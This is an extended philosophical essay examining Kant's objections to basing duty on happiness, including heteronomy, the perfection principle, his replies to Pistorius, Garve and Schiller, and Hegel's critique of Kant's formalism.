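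Kant then supposes that everyone takes pleasure in the same objects and agrees about how to get them. Even then, he says, self-love could not be a law, because "this unanimity itself would be only contingent". For example, even if everyone alive wanted a house by the sea, a child born tomorrow might not.

Someone might reply that human nature guarantees the agreement. Kant answers that the necessity would then be physical, and we would pursue our pleasures as inevitably as we yawn when we see others yawn. That would explain what people do, but it would not show that they ought to do it. He says it would be better to hold that there are no practical laws at all, only advice for satisfying our desires, than to call principles like these laws.

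Kant compares facts about pleasure with the rules of chemistry, which was not yet an exact science in the 1780s. People call chemical rules laws of nature because they suppose that with deeper insight they could know them a priori. But no deeper insight would turn facts about pleasure into practical laws, because even necessary facts about pleasure would still only describe what people are like.

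Kant raises a further objection in the remark on Theorem III. Some writers had argued that since everyone desires happiness, the pursuit of it must be a universal law. Kant replies that if everyone acted on that maxim, they would come into conflict, because each person's object is their own welfare. He recalls a remark attributed to Francis I of France about the Emperor Charles V, when both wanted Milan: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also." This objection depends on people wanting things they cannot all have, so it would have no force against an ingredient of happiness that people could share without loss.

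### Why perfection fails as well

Kant objects to more than his predecessors' reliance on experience, since he also rejects Wolff's principle of perfection, which he classes as rational. His table of rival principles, in a remark on the last of the four theorems, has two classes. The empirical class contains education (which he associates with Montaigne), the civil constitution (Mandeville), physical feeling (Epicurus) and moral feeling (Francis Hutcheson, a Scottish philosopher who thought that we perceive right and wrong through a special sense). The rational class contains perfection (Wolff and the Stoics) and the will of God (the German theologian Christian August Crusius).

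Kant refutes the appeal to moral feeling separately. Its defenders said that virtue brings satisfaction and vice brings torment. Kant answers that wrongdoing torments only someone who already cares about doing right, and that a man "must be at least half honest" even to form a conception of such feelings. The notion of duty must therefore come before these feelings and cannot be derived from them.

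Perfection was harder to dismiss, and Kant's objection to it changed between 1785 and 1788. In the *Groundwork* he called the concept empty and indefinite, because it does not help us find, in all possible reality, the greatest sum suitable for us. People who try to define it, he argued, tend to reason in a circle, tacitly assuming the morality they meant to explain. Still, he would choose perfection over moral feeling, because it at least refers the question to pure reason rather than to feeling.

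In 1788 Kant tried to show that a principle of perfection is empirical after all. Perfection in practice means only fitness for some end, so the end has to come first. He says that an end that comes before the practical rule and determines the will is "always empirical". On this view, people cultivate their talents because talents are useful in life, and anyone who follows God's will without a prior moral principle must be hoping for the happiness that God can give.

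The weak point is the word "always". Wolff's followers could claim that reason itself recognizes the development of human powers as an end, whether or not anyone expects to enjoy it. Kant has not shown that this claim is wrong. He has only assumed that an end that comes before the moral law can move us only through pleasure, as Theorems I and II imply. So in 1788 his case against a rational principle depends on his psychology of desire.

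### Heteronomy

Kant had another objection to perfection, which he thought applied to all the rival principles. In the *Groundwork* he contrasts autonomy, in which the will gives itself the law, with heteronomy, in which it takes its law from some object. Under heteronomy every requirement has the form "I ought to do this because I want that". Kant says this is so whether inclination picks out the object, as with happiness, or reason does, as with perfection. In either case there must be "yet another law" by which I will the object.

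Kant gives two separate reasons for rejecting such principles in that passage. First, the further law would have to come from the nature of the person, such as what satisfies their feelings or their reason. We could know this only from experience, so the law would be contingent. He then adds, "Not only so, but it is inevitably only heteronomy", since the will would not be giving itself the law. So in 1785 he regarded heteronomy as a fault distinct from resting on experience. Theorem IV of 1788 makes autonomy the sole principle of all moral laws.

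Korsgaard restates the point in terms of how laws depend on one another. Suppose we ought to keep our promises only because we ought to obey God, and God commands us to keep them. Then the law about promises binds only people who are bound by the law about obeying God. But a categorical imperative must bind every rational being, so it cannot depend on a further law that binds only some of them. She does not mention happiness here, and her argument does not depend on how we know what God commands.

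The heteronomy argument concerns where a law gets its authority, and it leaves open what the law tells people to do. Kant says that a rational will may aim at other people's happiness, as long as this does not depend on an existing sympathy for them. In his example, I may aim at my own happiness and assume that every finite being aims at its own, but my maxim can become a law only if I include the happiness of others. *Consequentialism, Egoism, and the Moral Law* (2010) argues against Kant that even if the ground of the will must be formal, the basic principle of right could still tell us to bring about good results. A law with no foundation in anyone's happiness might still require people to promote as much happiness as they can.

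### Suppose honesty were part of any happy life

Kant thus has at least four arguments against founding morality on happiness: his 1785 argument that happiness is indeterminate, the argument that agreement about it would be contingent, the reduction of all non-moral motives to pleasure, and the argument from heteronomy. The dependence claim is that his a priori account of duty works only if happiness is merely empirical. This claim is true only if all of these arguments fail once someone knows part of happiness a priori.

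To test this, suppose a philosopher proves by reasoning alone that honesty is part of any happy life. She means that a dishonest life cannot be a happy one, much as a game nobody could lose would not be a contest. She is not claiming that liars tend to lose their friends or sleep badly, which we could learn only from experience. Kant would object to the supposition itself. *Kantian Eudaimonism* quotes him as writing in 1797 that a happiness not based on empirical causes would be a "self-contradictory absurdity". He is right on his own definition of happiness, but he cannot use it against an opponent who defines happiness differently. The proof should therefore be taken to be about happiness in the sense of a life that goes well.

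Kant's own example of a deposit can serve here. Marta is holding money that a friend deposited with her. The friend has died and left no record of it, so she could safely keep it. Kant would have her ask whether everyone could deny a deposit that nobody can prove, and he thinks she would see at once that there would then be no deposits. But Marta has read the philosopher's proof, and she asks whether "be honest, because no dishonest life is happy" is a law for her.

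Kant argued in 1785 that nobody can say what the whole of happiness consists in. Marta cannot say it either, but she knows one part of it for certain, and that is enough for her to conclude that she should not keep the money. Kant's argument still counts against rules about wealth or a long life, but not against this rule.

Kant has one partial reply. Nobody achieves complete happiness, and Marta, who is poor and ill, certainly will not. Even if every completely happy life is honest, it does not follow that an honest poor life is better for her than a dishonest comfortable one. Every good loaf contains salt, but someone who has no flour gains nothing by adding it. The philosopher must therefore prove the stronger claim that dishonesty makes any life worse overall, whatever it gains in other ways. If she can prove this, Marta has a definite rule, and the argument from indeterminacy fails against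 it. That argument therefore works only if experience is our sole guide to every part of happiness.

If the proof is sound, honesty is part of happiness for every possible human being. Kant also holds that every finite rational being necessarily wishes to be happy. So it is not a contingent fact that Marta's rule applies to everyone.

Kant could reply that a law must hold for *every* rational being, God included, whereas only beings with needs wish for happiness. This does not help much. On his own account God has no obligations, since a perfectly good will cannot go against the law, so a rule that applied to all finite rational beings would apply to everyone who can have a duty. His remark about yawning is a better reply. Marta cannot help wanting happiness, but that does not by itself show that she ought to do anything. This objection is serious, but it concerns the source of the rule's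 authority rather than whether agreement about happiness is contingent, so it belongs to the argument from heteronomy. The contingency argument itself fails if honesty is a priori part of happiness.

**The reduction to pleasure.** Kant could say that if Marta returns the money because honesty is part of her happiness, she does it for the agreeableness she expects, and her motive is the same in kind as that of the man with his theatre ticket. This would be so even if she knew a priori that the agreeableness would come. So this argument can still hold if part of happiness is a priori, provided that his account of motives is true.

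Marta would probably say that Kant has misdescribed her. If she wanted only agreeableness, she should be willing to give up honesty for a larger amount of it from another source, and she is not, just as most parents would not exchange their child for a more entertaining one. Kant has to say that she is mistaken about her own motives, and he has not shown this by pointing out that people sometimes leave a speech to go to dinner. Samamé (2013), in *Las objeciones de Kant al principio de felicidad*, finds that Kant's objections in the second *Critique* all rest on a hedonistic conception of happiness, and suggests that with a different conception he would probably not have separated morality from happiness so sharply.

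Kant can also use his remark about the half-honest man to reply without claiming that Marta is after pleasure. If she would not exchange honesty for anything, perhaps she already regards it as a duty, and her life would go badly without it *because* she regards it so. Then her happiness depends on the duty, and not the other way round. Her philosopher would have to show that dishonesty spoils a life for some other reason, and might argue that friendship requires people to know each other as they are, and that a life without friends is a poor one even for someone with no conscience.

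Kant can accept both the proof and Marta's account of her motives and still object that her rule is heteronomous. The rule tells her to be honest because she must live happily. Even if the link between honesty and happiness is as certain as the rule for bisecting a line, it gives honesty only the authority that the aim of happiness already has. So if the only reason to pursue happiness is that Marta inevitably wants it, she ought to return the money only as a means to getting what she wants, or as part of getting it.

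This argument does not depend on how we know what happiness is, or on whether all non-moral motives reduce to pleasure. If it is sound, the dependence claim is false. Kant could learn that honesty is part of every happy life, or even everything about happiness a priori, and still deny that duty is based on happiness.

### Does the heteronomy argument stand on its own?

Korsgaard's point about derived laws gives the argument some independent support, since it applies to laws on any subject. But as Korsgaard notes, a law that depends on a further law can still bind everyone, provided that the further law does. Marta's philosopher can accept this and say that "live well" is itself the fundamental law, that it depends on nothing else, and that it binds every human being whether or not they feel like living well. Honesty, as a part of living well, then binds everyone too. Kant therefore needs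 a reason why "live well" cannot be a fundamental law.

One reason Kant gives is that a command to be happy would be foolish, because nobody commands people to do what they already inevitably want. This reason is weak, because people who want to be happy still do things that make them miserable, so they might well need the command. Kant himself thought that the man with gout has a duty to promote his own happiness, and although he derived that duty from morality, he evidently did not find it foolish.

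Kant's main reason in 1788 is that the object of a law "can never be given otherwise than empirically". If that is true, "live well" must move us either by its form alone or through experience, and since it names an object, it must do so through experience. Marta's philosopher denies this. She claims to have found an end that is neither a bare form nor a discovery about what pleases people, and Kant cannot refute her by assuming that there are no such ends. According to Moral Apologetics' summary, John Hare traces Kant's troubles over both happiness and morality to "overstrict dichotomies", and the division of all principles into formal and empirical looks like one of them.

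Reath finds Theorem I convincing for principles whose force depends on an interest people happen to have, but asks why *every* principle that rests on an end should be of this kind. Defenders of perfection could say that it is good in itself and has a claim on anyone able to appreciate it. He offers Kant two replies. First, people can reject many of the proposed ends without obvious irrationality. Second, a theory that starts from something good can only present it for us to consider. We have a reason to pursue it if we respond with interest, but otherwise the theory has to show that we *ought* to respond, which requires a law that comes before the good.

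This argument is better than the one Kant gave in 1788 because it does not assume that the good in question is a source of pleasure or that we know it from experience. It is effective against Wolff, since it is hard to show that someone indifferent to the perfection of the human race has made an error in reasoning. It is less effective against "live well", since it is hard to imagine anyone seriously asking why they should live well rather than badly.

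Marta's philosopher can also turn Reath's demand around and ask why anyone ought to respond to the moral law. Reath answers that this law is constitutive of purely rational willing, meaning that it defines such willing, somewhat as the rules of grammar define what counts as speaking a language, so nobody who wills from reason alone can coherently reject it. He adds that this leaves open whether we must be "in the business of pure willing" at all, and that Kant settles the matter in 1788 by appealing to what he calls the fact of reason. Reath understands this fact as our everyday recognition that moral demands have authority over us even when we have strong reasons of other kinds. That may be a good answer, but it is not a proof, and the philosopher can say that people recognize the authority of living well in much the same way.

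Kant might point out that "live well" is hard to reject largely because it has so little content. Once someone defines it as wealth or talent, people can reject it again. Most theories of happiness face this difficulty, but the proof about honesty was meant to overcome it by deriving from "live well" at least one definite instruction that nobody who accepts the principle can refuse. Kant would then have to argue that Marta's philosopher had tacitly included the moral law in her idea of a good life, as he had accused the defenders of perfection of doing. Whether she had would depend on the details of her proof, especially on whether she could explain what dishonesty does to a life without first assuming that it is wrong.

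## The first critics and Kant's replies, 1786 to 1798

Hermann Andreas Pistorius (1730–1798), a pastor who reviewed the *Groundwork* anonymously in 1786, thought that Kant could not explain his moral law without a prior idea of the good. In the 1790s the essayist Christian Garve complained that Kant's ethics gives people no motive, and the poet Friedrich Schiller objected that it sets duty against feeling. Kant answered all three. In these answers, and in the system of duties he published in 1797, he also explained what place happiness has in a moral life.

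### Pistorius on what makes a law good

Kant opens the *Groundwork* by claiming that only a good will is good without limitation, and then says that a will is good because of the law it follows. Pistorius objected that Kant should first have explained what "good" means. "What is good anyway?" he asked, in the translation given in Kleingeld's *Kant on 'Good', the Good, and the Duty*. Defining good as whatever everyone approves of would not help, because one can still ask whether they are right to approve of it.

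In *The Law and the Good*, Timmermann sets out the argument behind the question. Following a law is not enough to make a will good, since a gangster who never breaks his rule of killing informers also acts on principle. The law itself must be good, and Pistorius saw no way to tell whether a law is good except by the end it serves. Kant recognizes only one moral law, so he might reply that there is no bad one to confuse it with. But Timmermann points out that Pistorius could still ask what recommends that law to us.

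In the *Critique of Practical Reason* Kant defended what he called a paradox of method, meaning a claim contrary to received opinion. He held that good and evil must be determined after the moral law and by means of it, not before it. He argued for this indirectly, by supposing that Pistorius was right to put the good first and trying to show that nothing would then be good in itself.

1. Suppose we settle what is good before we have any moral law.
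2. Merely picturing an object does not make anyone pursue it, so something has to connect the object with the will.
3. If no law does this, only the prospect of pleasure can.
4. So "good" would mean whatever promises pleasure, and only experience could teach people what that is.
5. But people distinguish the good from the pleasant. They expect a judgement that something is good to rest on reasons that anyone could share.
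6. Someone could reply that "good" means whatever is a *means* to pleasure, since reason can judge means.
7. Then nothing would be good in itself. Everything good would be good for something else, and in the end for a feeling.

Kant used the German language to show that people distinguish the good from the pleasant. Latin has only *bonum* and *malum*, whereas German separates *das Gute*, the good, from *das Wohl*, well-being, and *das Böse*, evil, from *das Übel*, what is bad for someone. A man who has surgery finds it an *Übel*, yet he and everyone else judge it good. When a man who enjoys tormenting peaceful people finally gets a beating, it is bad for him, but everyone approves of it, even if nothing else comes of it, and Kant thinks the man's own reason must approve too. People laughed at the Stoic who cried out in an attack of gout that he would never admit pain to be an evil. Kant thought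 the Stoic was right, because pain lowered the worth of his condition but not of his person, whereas a single lie would have lowered his pride.

The surgery is the weakest of these examples because it is good only as a means to the patient's later well-being. The Stoic illustrates Kant's distinction better. On this account a person's own happiness is a *Wohl*. Kleingeld infers that desiring our own happiness doesn't by itself entitle us to call it good, or even a "non-moral good". Strictly speaking, Kant applies "good" to actions and ways of acting, and to their results only because the actions are good.

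Pistorius could reject the claim that only pleasure can connect an object with the will if no law does. He had not said that the good is pleasure, and Kant relies here on the same account of motives as in his theorems. Kleingeld's reading avoids this difficulty. She argues that to call an action good is to say that there is sufficient reason to do it. Someone who calls an object good but can give no reason is merely insisting on it, and someone who can give a reason is relying on a rational standard that comes before the good. This argument is more convincing, but it rules out fewer accounts of the good. Aristotle gave a reason for his account, the function argument, and Kleingeld's point doesn't show that reasons of that kind must fail.

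Pistorius might also have accepted the conclusion that everything good is good for something, because he had complained that he could not understand how a thing could be good without being good for anything. Timmermann therefore looks for a better reason to resist it, and uses coffee as an example. Someone can justify grinding beans by saying that he wants to make coffee, but if we ask why he wants coffee, he can only say that he would like some. If water is scarce and his neighbour wants it for tea, neither has given the other a reason to hand it over. This would still be true if the neighbour liked coffee too, because they would still be competing for the water.

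Many interpreters think Kant's main complaint here is that people agree about pleasure only by accident. Timmermann disagrees, and adds that even knowing a priori what pleases each of us would not help, since one person's pleasure would still give another no reason. If he is right, Kant's argument does not depend on happiness being empirical. But it applies only to happiness understood as pleasure. When Marta's philosopher says that dishonesty makes a life worse, other people can dispute her claim with reasons, as Kant requires of a judgement about the good.

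Kant's reply did not satisfy Pistorius, who raised the objection again in his review of the second *Critique*. According to *The Original Empty Formalism Objection* (2021), Kant's explicit response merely reaffirmed his position. Timmermann thinks it went far beyond that. Kant did offer a new argument, but it will not persuade anyone who rejects his view that only law or pleasure can move people.

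### Garve on motives

Christian Garve (1742–1798) attacked Kant's claim that morality teaches us how to be worthy of happiness and not how to be happy. In his *Essays* of 1792, which Walschots quotes, he said he could follow the distinction in theory but found no such "division of desires and strivings" when he examined his own heart. He could not see how anyone could know they wanted to deserve happiness without also wanting to have it.

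Garve also argued that every motive, including the motive for obeying the moral law, comes from happiness in the most general sense. He defined a good state as one that a person prefers to others while they are in it, and happiness in this sense as a series of such states. A law needs motives, he reasoned, and we can choose or have a motive only if we have already noticed that some states are better than others.

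Kant answered Garve in *On the Common Saying* (1793), often called *Theory and Practice*. He wrote that he had never asked people to give up happiness, because no finite rational being can, but only to set it aside when duty commands. Garve had summed up Kant's view by saying that the virtuous person, insofar as he is virtuous, never strives to be happy. Kant accepted this as a description of doing one's duty, but not of the rest of a virtuous person's life. For example, a shopkeeper shouldn't consider his happiness when deciding whether to give the right change, but he may close early to go fishing.

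Kant replied that Garve's argument uses "good" in two senses. When we compare states as more or less desirable, we are comparing amounts of the same thing. An action that duty requires differs in kind from one that duty forbids, however much the forbidden one would add to our happiness. This criticism is fair. If "better" means only "preferred", Garve is right that people who do their duty regard it as better, but it does not follow that they do it in order to be happy. He reaches that conclusion only by using "happiness" to mean whatever people prefer.

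Kant held that the moral law itself, rather than the desire for happiness, moves people to act morally, through the respect it inspires. Garve's failure to find a motive separate from that desire in his own heart is weak evidence against this, because Kant did not think that people can see their own motives clearly. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), he wrote that nobody can look deeply enough into his own heart to be certain that his purpose was pure in even one action. But looking inward cannot confirm Kant's view either, so he has to rely on our everyday recognition that we ought to do some things whether or not they benefit us.

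Garve repeated his charge in 1798, writing that Kant's ethics "destroys all incentives that can move the human being to act." Kant had once been close to agreeing. In *Kant's Moderate Cynicism and the Harmony between Virtue and Worldly Happiness*, Forman quotes lecture notes from as late as the winter of 1783–84 in which Kant says that reason makes our duties certain, but that we would have no incentive to perform them without God and a future life. By 1793 he denied that duty needs this support.

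Forman thinks Kant's reply to Garve leaves a problem. Kant permits people to pursue happiness, but if honest people regularly did worse than those prepared to lie, happiness would be mostly out of reach for anyone with a firm rule of honesty. Forman finds a remedy in Kant's scattered advice on how to live, which he calls "moderate Cynicism" after the ancient school that despised luxury. On this view, people have the best chance of happiness if they are willing to do without luxuries, though they need not refuse them. This fits well with virtue, since someone who can do without a large house has less reason to cheat for one. But the harmony between virtue and happiness is only contingent, so it does not make happiness the foundation of duty.

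### The circle

In 1796 and 1797 Kant replied to a further claim, that people who have done their duty feel a deep satisfaction and perhaps do their duty to get it. Walschots has no doubt that Kant associated this claim with Garve. Kant called anyone who makes it a eudaimonist, and he argued against it in the preface of 1797.

1. Someone who has resisted temptation, and knows that he has done a hard duty, feels a peace and satisfaction that we may well call happiness.
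2. The eudaimonist says that the man did his duty only because he expected this happiness.
3. But the man can expect it only from the awareness of having done his duty.
4. He must therefore regard himself as bound to do his duty before he thinks of the happiness, and without thinking of it.
5. So, on the eudaimonist's account, he can hope to be happy only if he is aware of doing his duty, and he can be moved to do his duty only if he already foresees being happy.

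Kant drew a general distinction from this. A pleasure is pathological, by which he meant that it depends on our sensory nature, if it has to come before we obey the law and move us to obey it. A pleasure is moral if we can feel it only because the law has come first. The eudaimonist treats a moral pleasure as if it were pathological.

The circle is a problem for anyone who says that people discover their duty by asking what would give them a clear conscience, since nobody has a bad conscience about something they think harmless. It is less of a problem for Garve's doubts about motives. Suppose a man knows he ought to visit his mother in hospital, and goes because he wants to feel like a good son on the way home. He knew his duty before he thought of the pleasure, so he has not reasoned in a circle. Kant would answer that the satisfaction belongs only to people who acted from duty, which this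 man did not. But the man may believe he acted from duty, and enjoy the drive home just as much, since on Kant's own account we do not see our motives clearly.

Walschots also replies on Kant's behalf that, in the second *Critique*, contentment with oneself comes from frequent practice, so a selfish man cannot get it from a single good act. Walschots contrasts this with Hutcheson's theory, on which even an entirely selfish person could feel moral pleasure after one benevolent act. On Kant's view, then, moral contentment is useless as an incentive to a beginner, though someone who has behaved well for thirty years might still have become attached to it.

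The circle argument matters for the dependence claim because Kant aims it at a "moral happiness" that its defenders say does not rest on empirical causes. He calls such a happiness self-contradictory, but the circle gives him a separate reason to deny that it could be the basis of duty. He could therefore reject at least one kind of non-empirical happiness as that basis without relying on the premise that happiness is empirical.

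Kant's charge of circularity does not apply to Marta's philosopher if she can explain the harm of dishonesty by its effect on friendship, without mentioning guilt. Kant would still need the argument from heteronomy against her.

### Schiller on duty and inclination

Friedrich Schiller (1759–1805) agreed with most of Kant's principles. In *On Grace and Dignity* (1793) he complained that Kant had presented duty too harshly, and he used the term "beautiful soul" for someone in whom duty and inclination are in harmony. A few years later he joked about the issue in a famous pair of epigrams, in which a man worries that he is not virtuous because he likes helping his friends, and is told that he must learn to despise them so that he can do "with disgust" what duty commands.

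Kant replied to Schiller's essay in a long note in the second edition of *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1794). Abbott translated the first part of the book in *Kant's Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works*. Kant said that he and Schiller agreed about the most important principles. He could not associate grace with the concept of duty, because duty constrains us unconditionally and grace is incompatible with constraint. But he thought it obvious that a virtuous person's temperament would be cheerful, not fearful and dejected. He held that someone who does their duty in a dejected mood secretly hates the law, while a cheerful heart is a sign of genuine virtue.

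The joke misrepresents Kant, who did not think that anyone should do their duty with disgust. Forman notes that commentators now give a milder reading of the notorious passages of the *Groundwork* about acting without inclination. On this reading, Kant means that a policy's moral worth is different from its power to satisfy our inclinations, not that the two are opposed.

Schiller's essay is harder to answer. He wanted inclination to have a part in virtue, whereas for Kant cheerfulness is only evidence of virtue. In the second *Critique* Kant wrote that right-thinking people find even sympathy a burden, and wish to be rid of it, when it moves them before they have considered their duty. In 1797 he described a man who has set his heart on some enjoyment but gives it up without hesitation, "though very reluctantly", when he realizes that it would make him neglect his sick father. Kant says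 this man proves his freedom in the highest degree. Schiller could reply that a son who gave up the enjoyment gladly would be just as free, and that his father would enjoy his company more.

### Four links between morality and happiness

Kant reconnects morality with happiness in four places: the indirect duty to look after one's own happiness, the duty to promote the happiness of others, the highest good, and self-contentment. Happiness might be something duty requires people to aim at, a cause that helps them do their duty, a reward for doing it, or something they deserve only if they are virtuous.

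Kant thought that nobody can have a direct duty to pursue their own happiness, because duty constrains us to adopt ends reluctantly, and everyone already wants to be happy. But poverty, pain and adversity tempt people to do wrong, so they may have an indirect duty to secure their health and a modest income. A cashier with heavy debts, for example, should get them under control partly because he handles other people's money. For the same reason, Kant said that the man with gout ought to look after his happiness. He insisted in 1797 that in such cases the end is the person's morality, and happiness is only a means of removing obstacles to it.

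The link is therefore causal, and Kleingeld points out that the duty extends only as far as morality requires. The same reasoning could even count against happiness, since Kant remarks in the *Groundwork* that good fortune often makes people arrogant. Someone corrupted by success would seem to have an indirect duty to have less of it, though Kant does not say so.

For Kant, the happiness of others belongs to the content of duty, as an end we must adopt. He argues that all of us want others to help us when we are in need, and so we make ourselves an end for them. We can will this as a universal law only if we also make them our ends. The duty commands a general policy of helping but sets no definite limits, so people must judge how much to do. Kant thinks that a law requiring everyone to sacrifice their own true needs would contradict itself. The people we help decide what belongs to their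 happiness, although we may decline to provide things we don't think belong to it.

Sudakov (2026), in *The Adjustment That Didn't Happen*, shows that the duty to promote the happiness of others was part of Kant's ethics from the start, though some historians regard it as a late concession that softened his original view. In the *Groundwork*, Kant imagined a prosperous man who harms nobody and helps nobody, and argued that this man cannot will his policy as a universal law because he may one day need help himself. In 1788 Kant said that a maxim of pursuing happiness can become a law only if it includes the happiness of others. In 1797 he only made the duty more prominent, by naming the happiness of others as one of two ends that everyone must adopt, the other being one's own perfection.

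Sudakov finds it less clear how Kant can justify the duty, since Kant rejects every principle based on a desired object. He suggests that the helper is moved by the other person in need, or the humanity in that person, and not by the things the person needs. This fits Kant's texts well. Sudakov also suggests that when people aim at others' happiness as well as their own, the aim becomes too indefinite to count as an external object. This is less convincing, because a vague aim can still be an aim at getting external things.

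In this duty, Kant clearly combines an a priori requirement with an empirical conception of happiness. Marta can know without empirical evidence that she ought to help her neighbour, but she has to ask him what he needs. If a philosopher discovered a priori what makes every life go well, Marta would have the same duty but would need to ask her neighbour less. Kant himself sometimes supposed that the helper knows best. He called it "bitter merit" to promote people's true welfare when they do not recognize it as such.

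In *On the Common Saying* Kant describes the highest good as "universal happiness combined with and in conformity with the purest morality" throughout the world. We have a duty to work towards it, but it is the final object of morality, not its foundation. Many critics have asked how he could include happiness in it if happiness is only a *Wohl*. Kleingeld's answer starts from the duty to promote the happiness of others. If everyone did their duty and had the power to succeed, everyone would be happy as a result of everyone's virtue. A person's own happiness therefore belongs to the highest good because everyone else has a duty to promote it. Kleingeld adds that the indirect duty to promote one's own happiness cannot explain this, since perfectly virtuous people would not need protection from temptation.

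She compares the duty to promote the highest good to a job in which an employer tells someone to make two wheels, then to weld some tubes together at odd angles. At some point the worker realizes that the result will be a bicycle, which adds no task but changes how they understand the work. Similarly, people gain no new duty from the idea of the highest good, but they learn what their duties amount to when taken together.

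On this reading the link is again one of content. But Kant also describes the highest good in an individual person, especially in the second *Critique*, as happiness in proportion to virtue. Here virtue is the condition of deserving happiness, and happiness is more like a reward that God would have to arrange. Reath (1988), in *Two Conceptions of the Highest Good in Kant*, argues that the proportion is not essential. He distinguishes a theological conception from a secular one, in which human beings bring about the highest good themselves, and thinks only the secular one follows from the moral law.

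That may be the better theory, but Kant did not simply replace one with the other. In his 1793 essay he describes a whole world of virtue and happiness, and in the same passage says that only part of it is in our power, so we need to believe in a moral ruler and a future life. He also says that the highest good offers people only the prospect of happiness in proportion to their worthiness, not of happiness as such. He says that a will which accepts this limit is not selfish, though Schopenhauer later called the whole arrangement a sham.

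In 1797 Kant complained that some writers misuse the word "happiness" when they call satisfaction with one's own conduct "moral happiness". He added that anyone who can be happy merely in knowing that they are upright already has the moral perfection that duty requires. On this account self-contentment is a result or reward of virtue. Kant did once write that cultivating such a feeling is a duty, which would make it part of what morality requires. But Kolomý (2025), in *Virtue Is Its Own Reward*, argues that Kant confused self-contentment with respect for the law in that passage.

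Kolomý distinguishes self-contentment from respect for the law because even the boldest criminal feels respect, whereas only people who act for the sake of the law feel content with themselves. Self-contentment is also more than a clear conscience, which is merely relief at not having to reproach oneself, because it includes enjoying one's freedom from inclinations. Kolomý concludes that self-contentment is not strictly part of happiness, since Kant defines happiness by the satisfaction of inclinations. It could still be part of well-being, as Elizondo has argued.

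Kant also described a warmer pleasure, "sweet merit", which people feel when they share by sympathy in the joy of those they have made happy. Walschots points out that nobody could do their duty for the sake of this reward, because we cannot be sure what will make other people happy, or that we will succeed.

Virtue can also be a condition of happiness in this life. Kant says in the second *Critique* that an upright man cannot be happy unless he is aware of his uprightness, because after a wrong act his self-reproach would spoil his enjoyment of everything else. This self-reproach, like the feelings of the half-honest man, presupposes the duty and so cannot be its basis.

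## Hegel, Bradley and Sidgwick on duty and satisfaction

Kant gave happiness several roles in moral life but never let it be the reason an action is a duty. Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel (1770–1831), the leading German philosopher of the generation after Kant, agreed that happiness cannot be the foundation of morality. But he thought Kant underrated it, because wanting to be happy already takes thought, and because nobody acts without finding some satisfaction in acting.

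### Hegel on happiness as ordered desire

Hegel explains where the idea of happiness comes from in the introduction to the *Philosophy of Right* (1821). People have many drives, and satisfying one often means sacrificing another. A boy with a little money, for example, wants both sweets and a kite. He cannot judge from his wish for sweets alone what they are worth compared with the kite, so if he just grabs one, his choice is arbitrary. Hegel says in the *Encyclopaedia of the Philosophical Sciences* that choosing this way leads to one enjoyment replacing another without end, with none satisfying for long. The boy does better once he compares his wishes with one another, with what they cost, and with the idea of being satisfied on the whole, which Hegel calls happiness.

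On this account, pursuing happiness is an achievement because it requires the ability to think about one's life, which a toddler who wants sweets does not yet have. Hegel says that in happiness "thought has already the upper hand" over natural impulse. Happiness is therefore the standard by which people rank their desires and give some of them up, and not just a sum of feelings.

This is only a first ordering, though. Through thought the boy learns to look for satisfaction as a whole, but when he grows up and asks whether his life should contain a farm or a law practice, Hegel gives "the casting vote" to his own likings. Hegel calls happiness a "merely imagined universality", which is very close to Kant's "ideal of imagination". Both think reflection supplies the form of happiness and people learn its content by living.

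Hegel denies that happiness can be the basis of morality because the things that make people happy are given to them. They find themselves with certain needs and tastes, and Hegel thinks the will is fully free only when its aim is freedom itself. This objection doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance, since Marta's adviser could tell her everything that would make her happy and each item would still be something she found herself wanting. The objection is close to Kant's argument from heteronomy. Hegel's position is some evidence that one can accept a richer account of happiness than Kant's, in which thought contributes to happiness, and still refuse to base duty on it.

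### The right to satisfaction

In his chapters on morality, Hegel claims that people have a right to find satisfaction in what they do. One reason comes from his account of action. An arsonist burns a barn because he wants revenge or the insurance money, not for the sake of arson in general. Hegel thinks good actions are similar, since even the most disinterested person would not act without an interest in what they were doing. His other reason is that human beings are alive and have needs. He thinks we may pursue ends that we did not freely choose and have only because we are living creatures, because "there is nothing degrading in being alive".

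Hegel argues that people feel satisfaction whenever they complete something, so its presence does not show that they were aiming at it. He uses this to attack two mistakes. Some moralists think that anyone who enjoys doing right has spoiled the act, and Hegel mocks them with a line borrowed from Schiller's epigram, "Do with abhorrence what duty enjoins." Other people conclude that a general who saved a city and became famous did it for the fame. Hegel calls them valets, who see no heroes because they are only valets.

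Kant could accept much of this. In a footnote to the *Groundwork*, he distinguished taking an interest in something from acting from interest. A nurse can care a great deal about her patient's recovery and still not be treating him for the pleasure it will give her. Kant also argued, against the eudaimonists, that the satisfaction of having done one's duty cannot be the reason for doing it.

Kant and Hegel disagree about how much weight welfare has against right. Hegel writes that "welfare without right is not a good", and adds that right without welfare is not the good either. He rejects the old saying that justice should be done though the world perish. Kant had defended it in 1795, taking it to mean that justice should prevail even if all the rogues in the world perish. Hegel doesn't let good intentions excuse wrongdoing, so he thinks St Crispin acted wrongly in stealing leather to make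 shoes for the poor. But he thinks a starving man has a *right* to steal a loaf, because the owner loses only one possession, whereas the man would otherwise lose his life and with it all his freedom. In 1797 Kant had considered a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself, and concluded that a court could not usefully punish him but that he had no right to do it. The shipwrecked man takes a life and the starving man only a loaf, but Kant's principle that need cannot make a wrong right seems to cover both cases.

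### The charge that duty is empty

Hegel praised Kant for teaching that people should do their duty for its own sake, and that they are free in doing so. But he complained that nobody can find out from this what their duty is.

1. Every action has some particular aim, and "do your duty" does not name one.
2. Kant will not let any end that comes before the law, such as happiness, supply the aim.
3. All that remains is the requirement that a maxim should not contradict itself when it becomes universal.
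4. But a contradiction needs something to contradict. There is no contradiction in a world without property, or without families, or even without human beings.
5. Theft contradicts something only if we already hold that there should be property.
6. So the test alone cannot show that theft is wrong, and people could use it to justify almost anything.

Kant said that if everyone denied deposits that nobody could prove, there would be no deposits. Hegel asked in an essay of 1802–03 what is contradictory about a world without deposits.

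The emptiness charge is connected with the right to satisfaction. When Hegel asks what my duty is, the only answers he can give at that stage of the book are to do what is right and to promote welfare, my own and other people's. These answers have content because they concern people who own things and need things. Hegel thinks that if Kant removes from duty everything that people want, he also removes its content. Hegel instead looks for duties in what he calls ethical life, meaning the family, economic life and the state. In the family, for example, a man's affection for his children becomes a set of obligations that he can recognize as his own.

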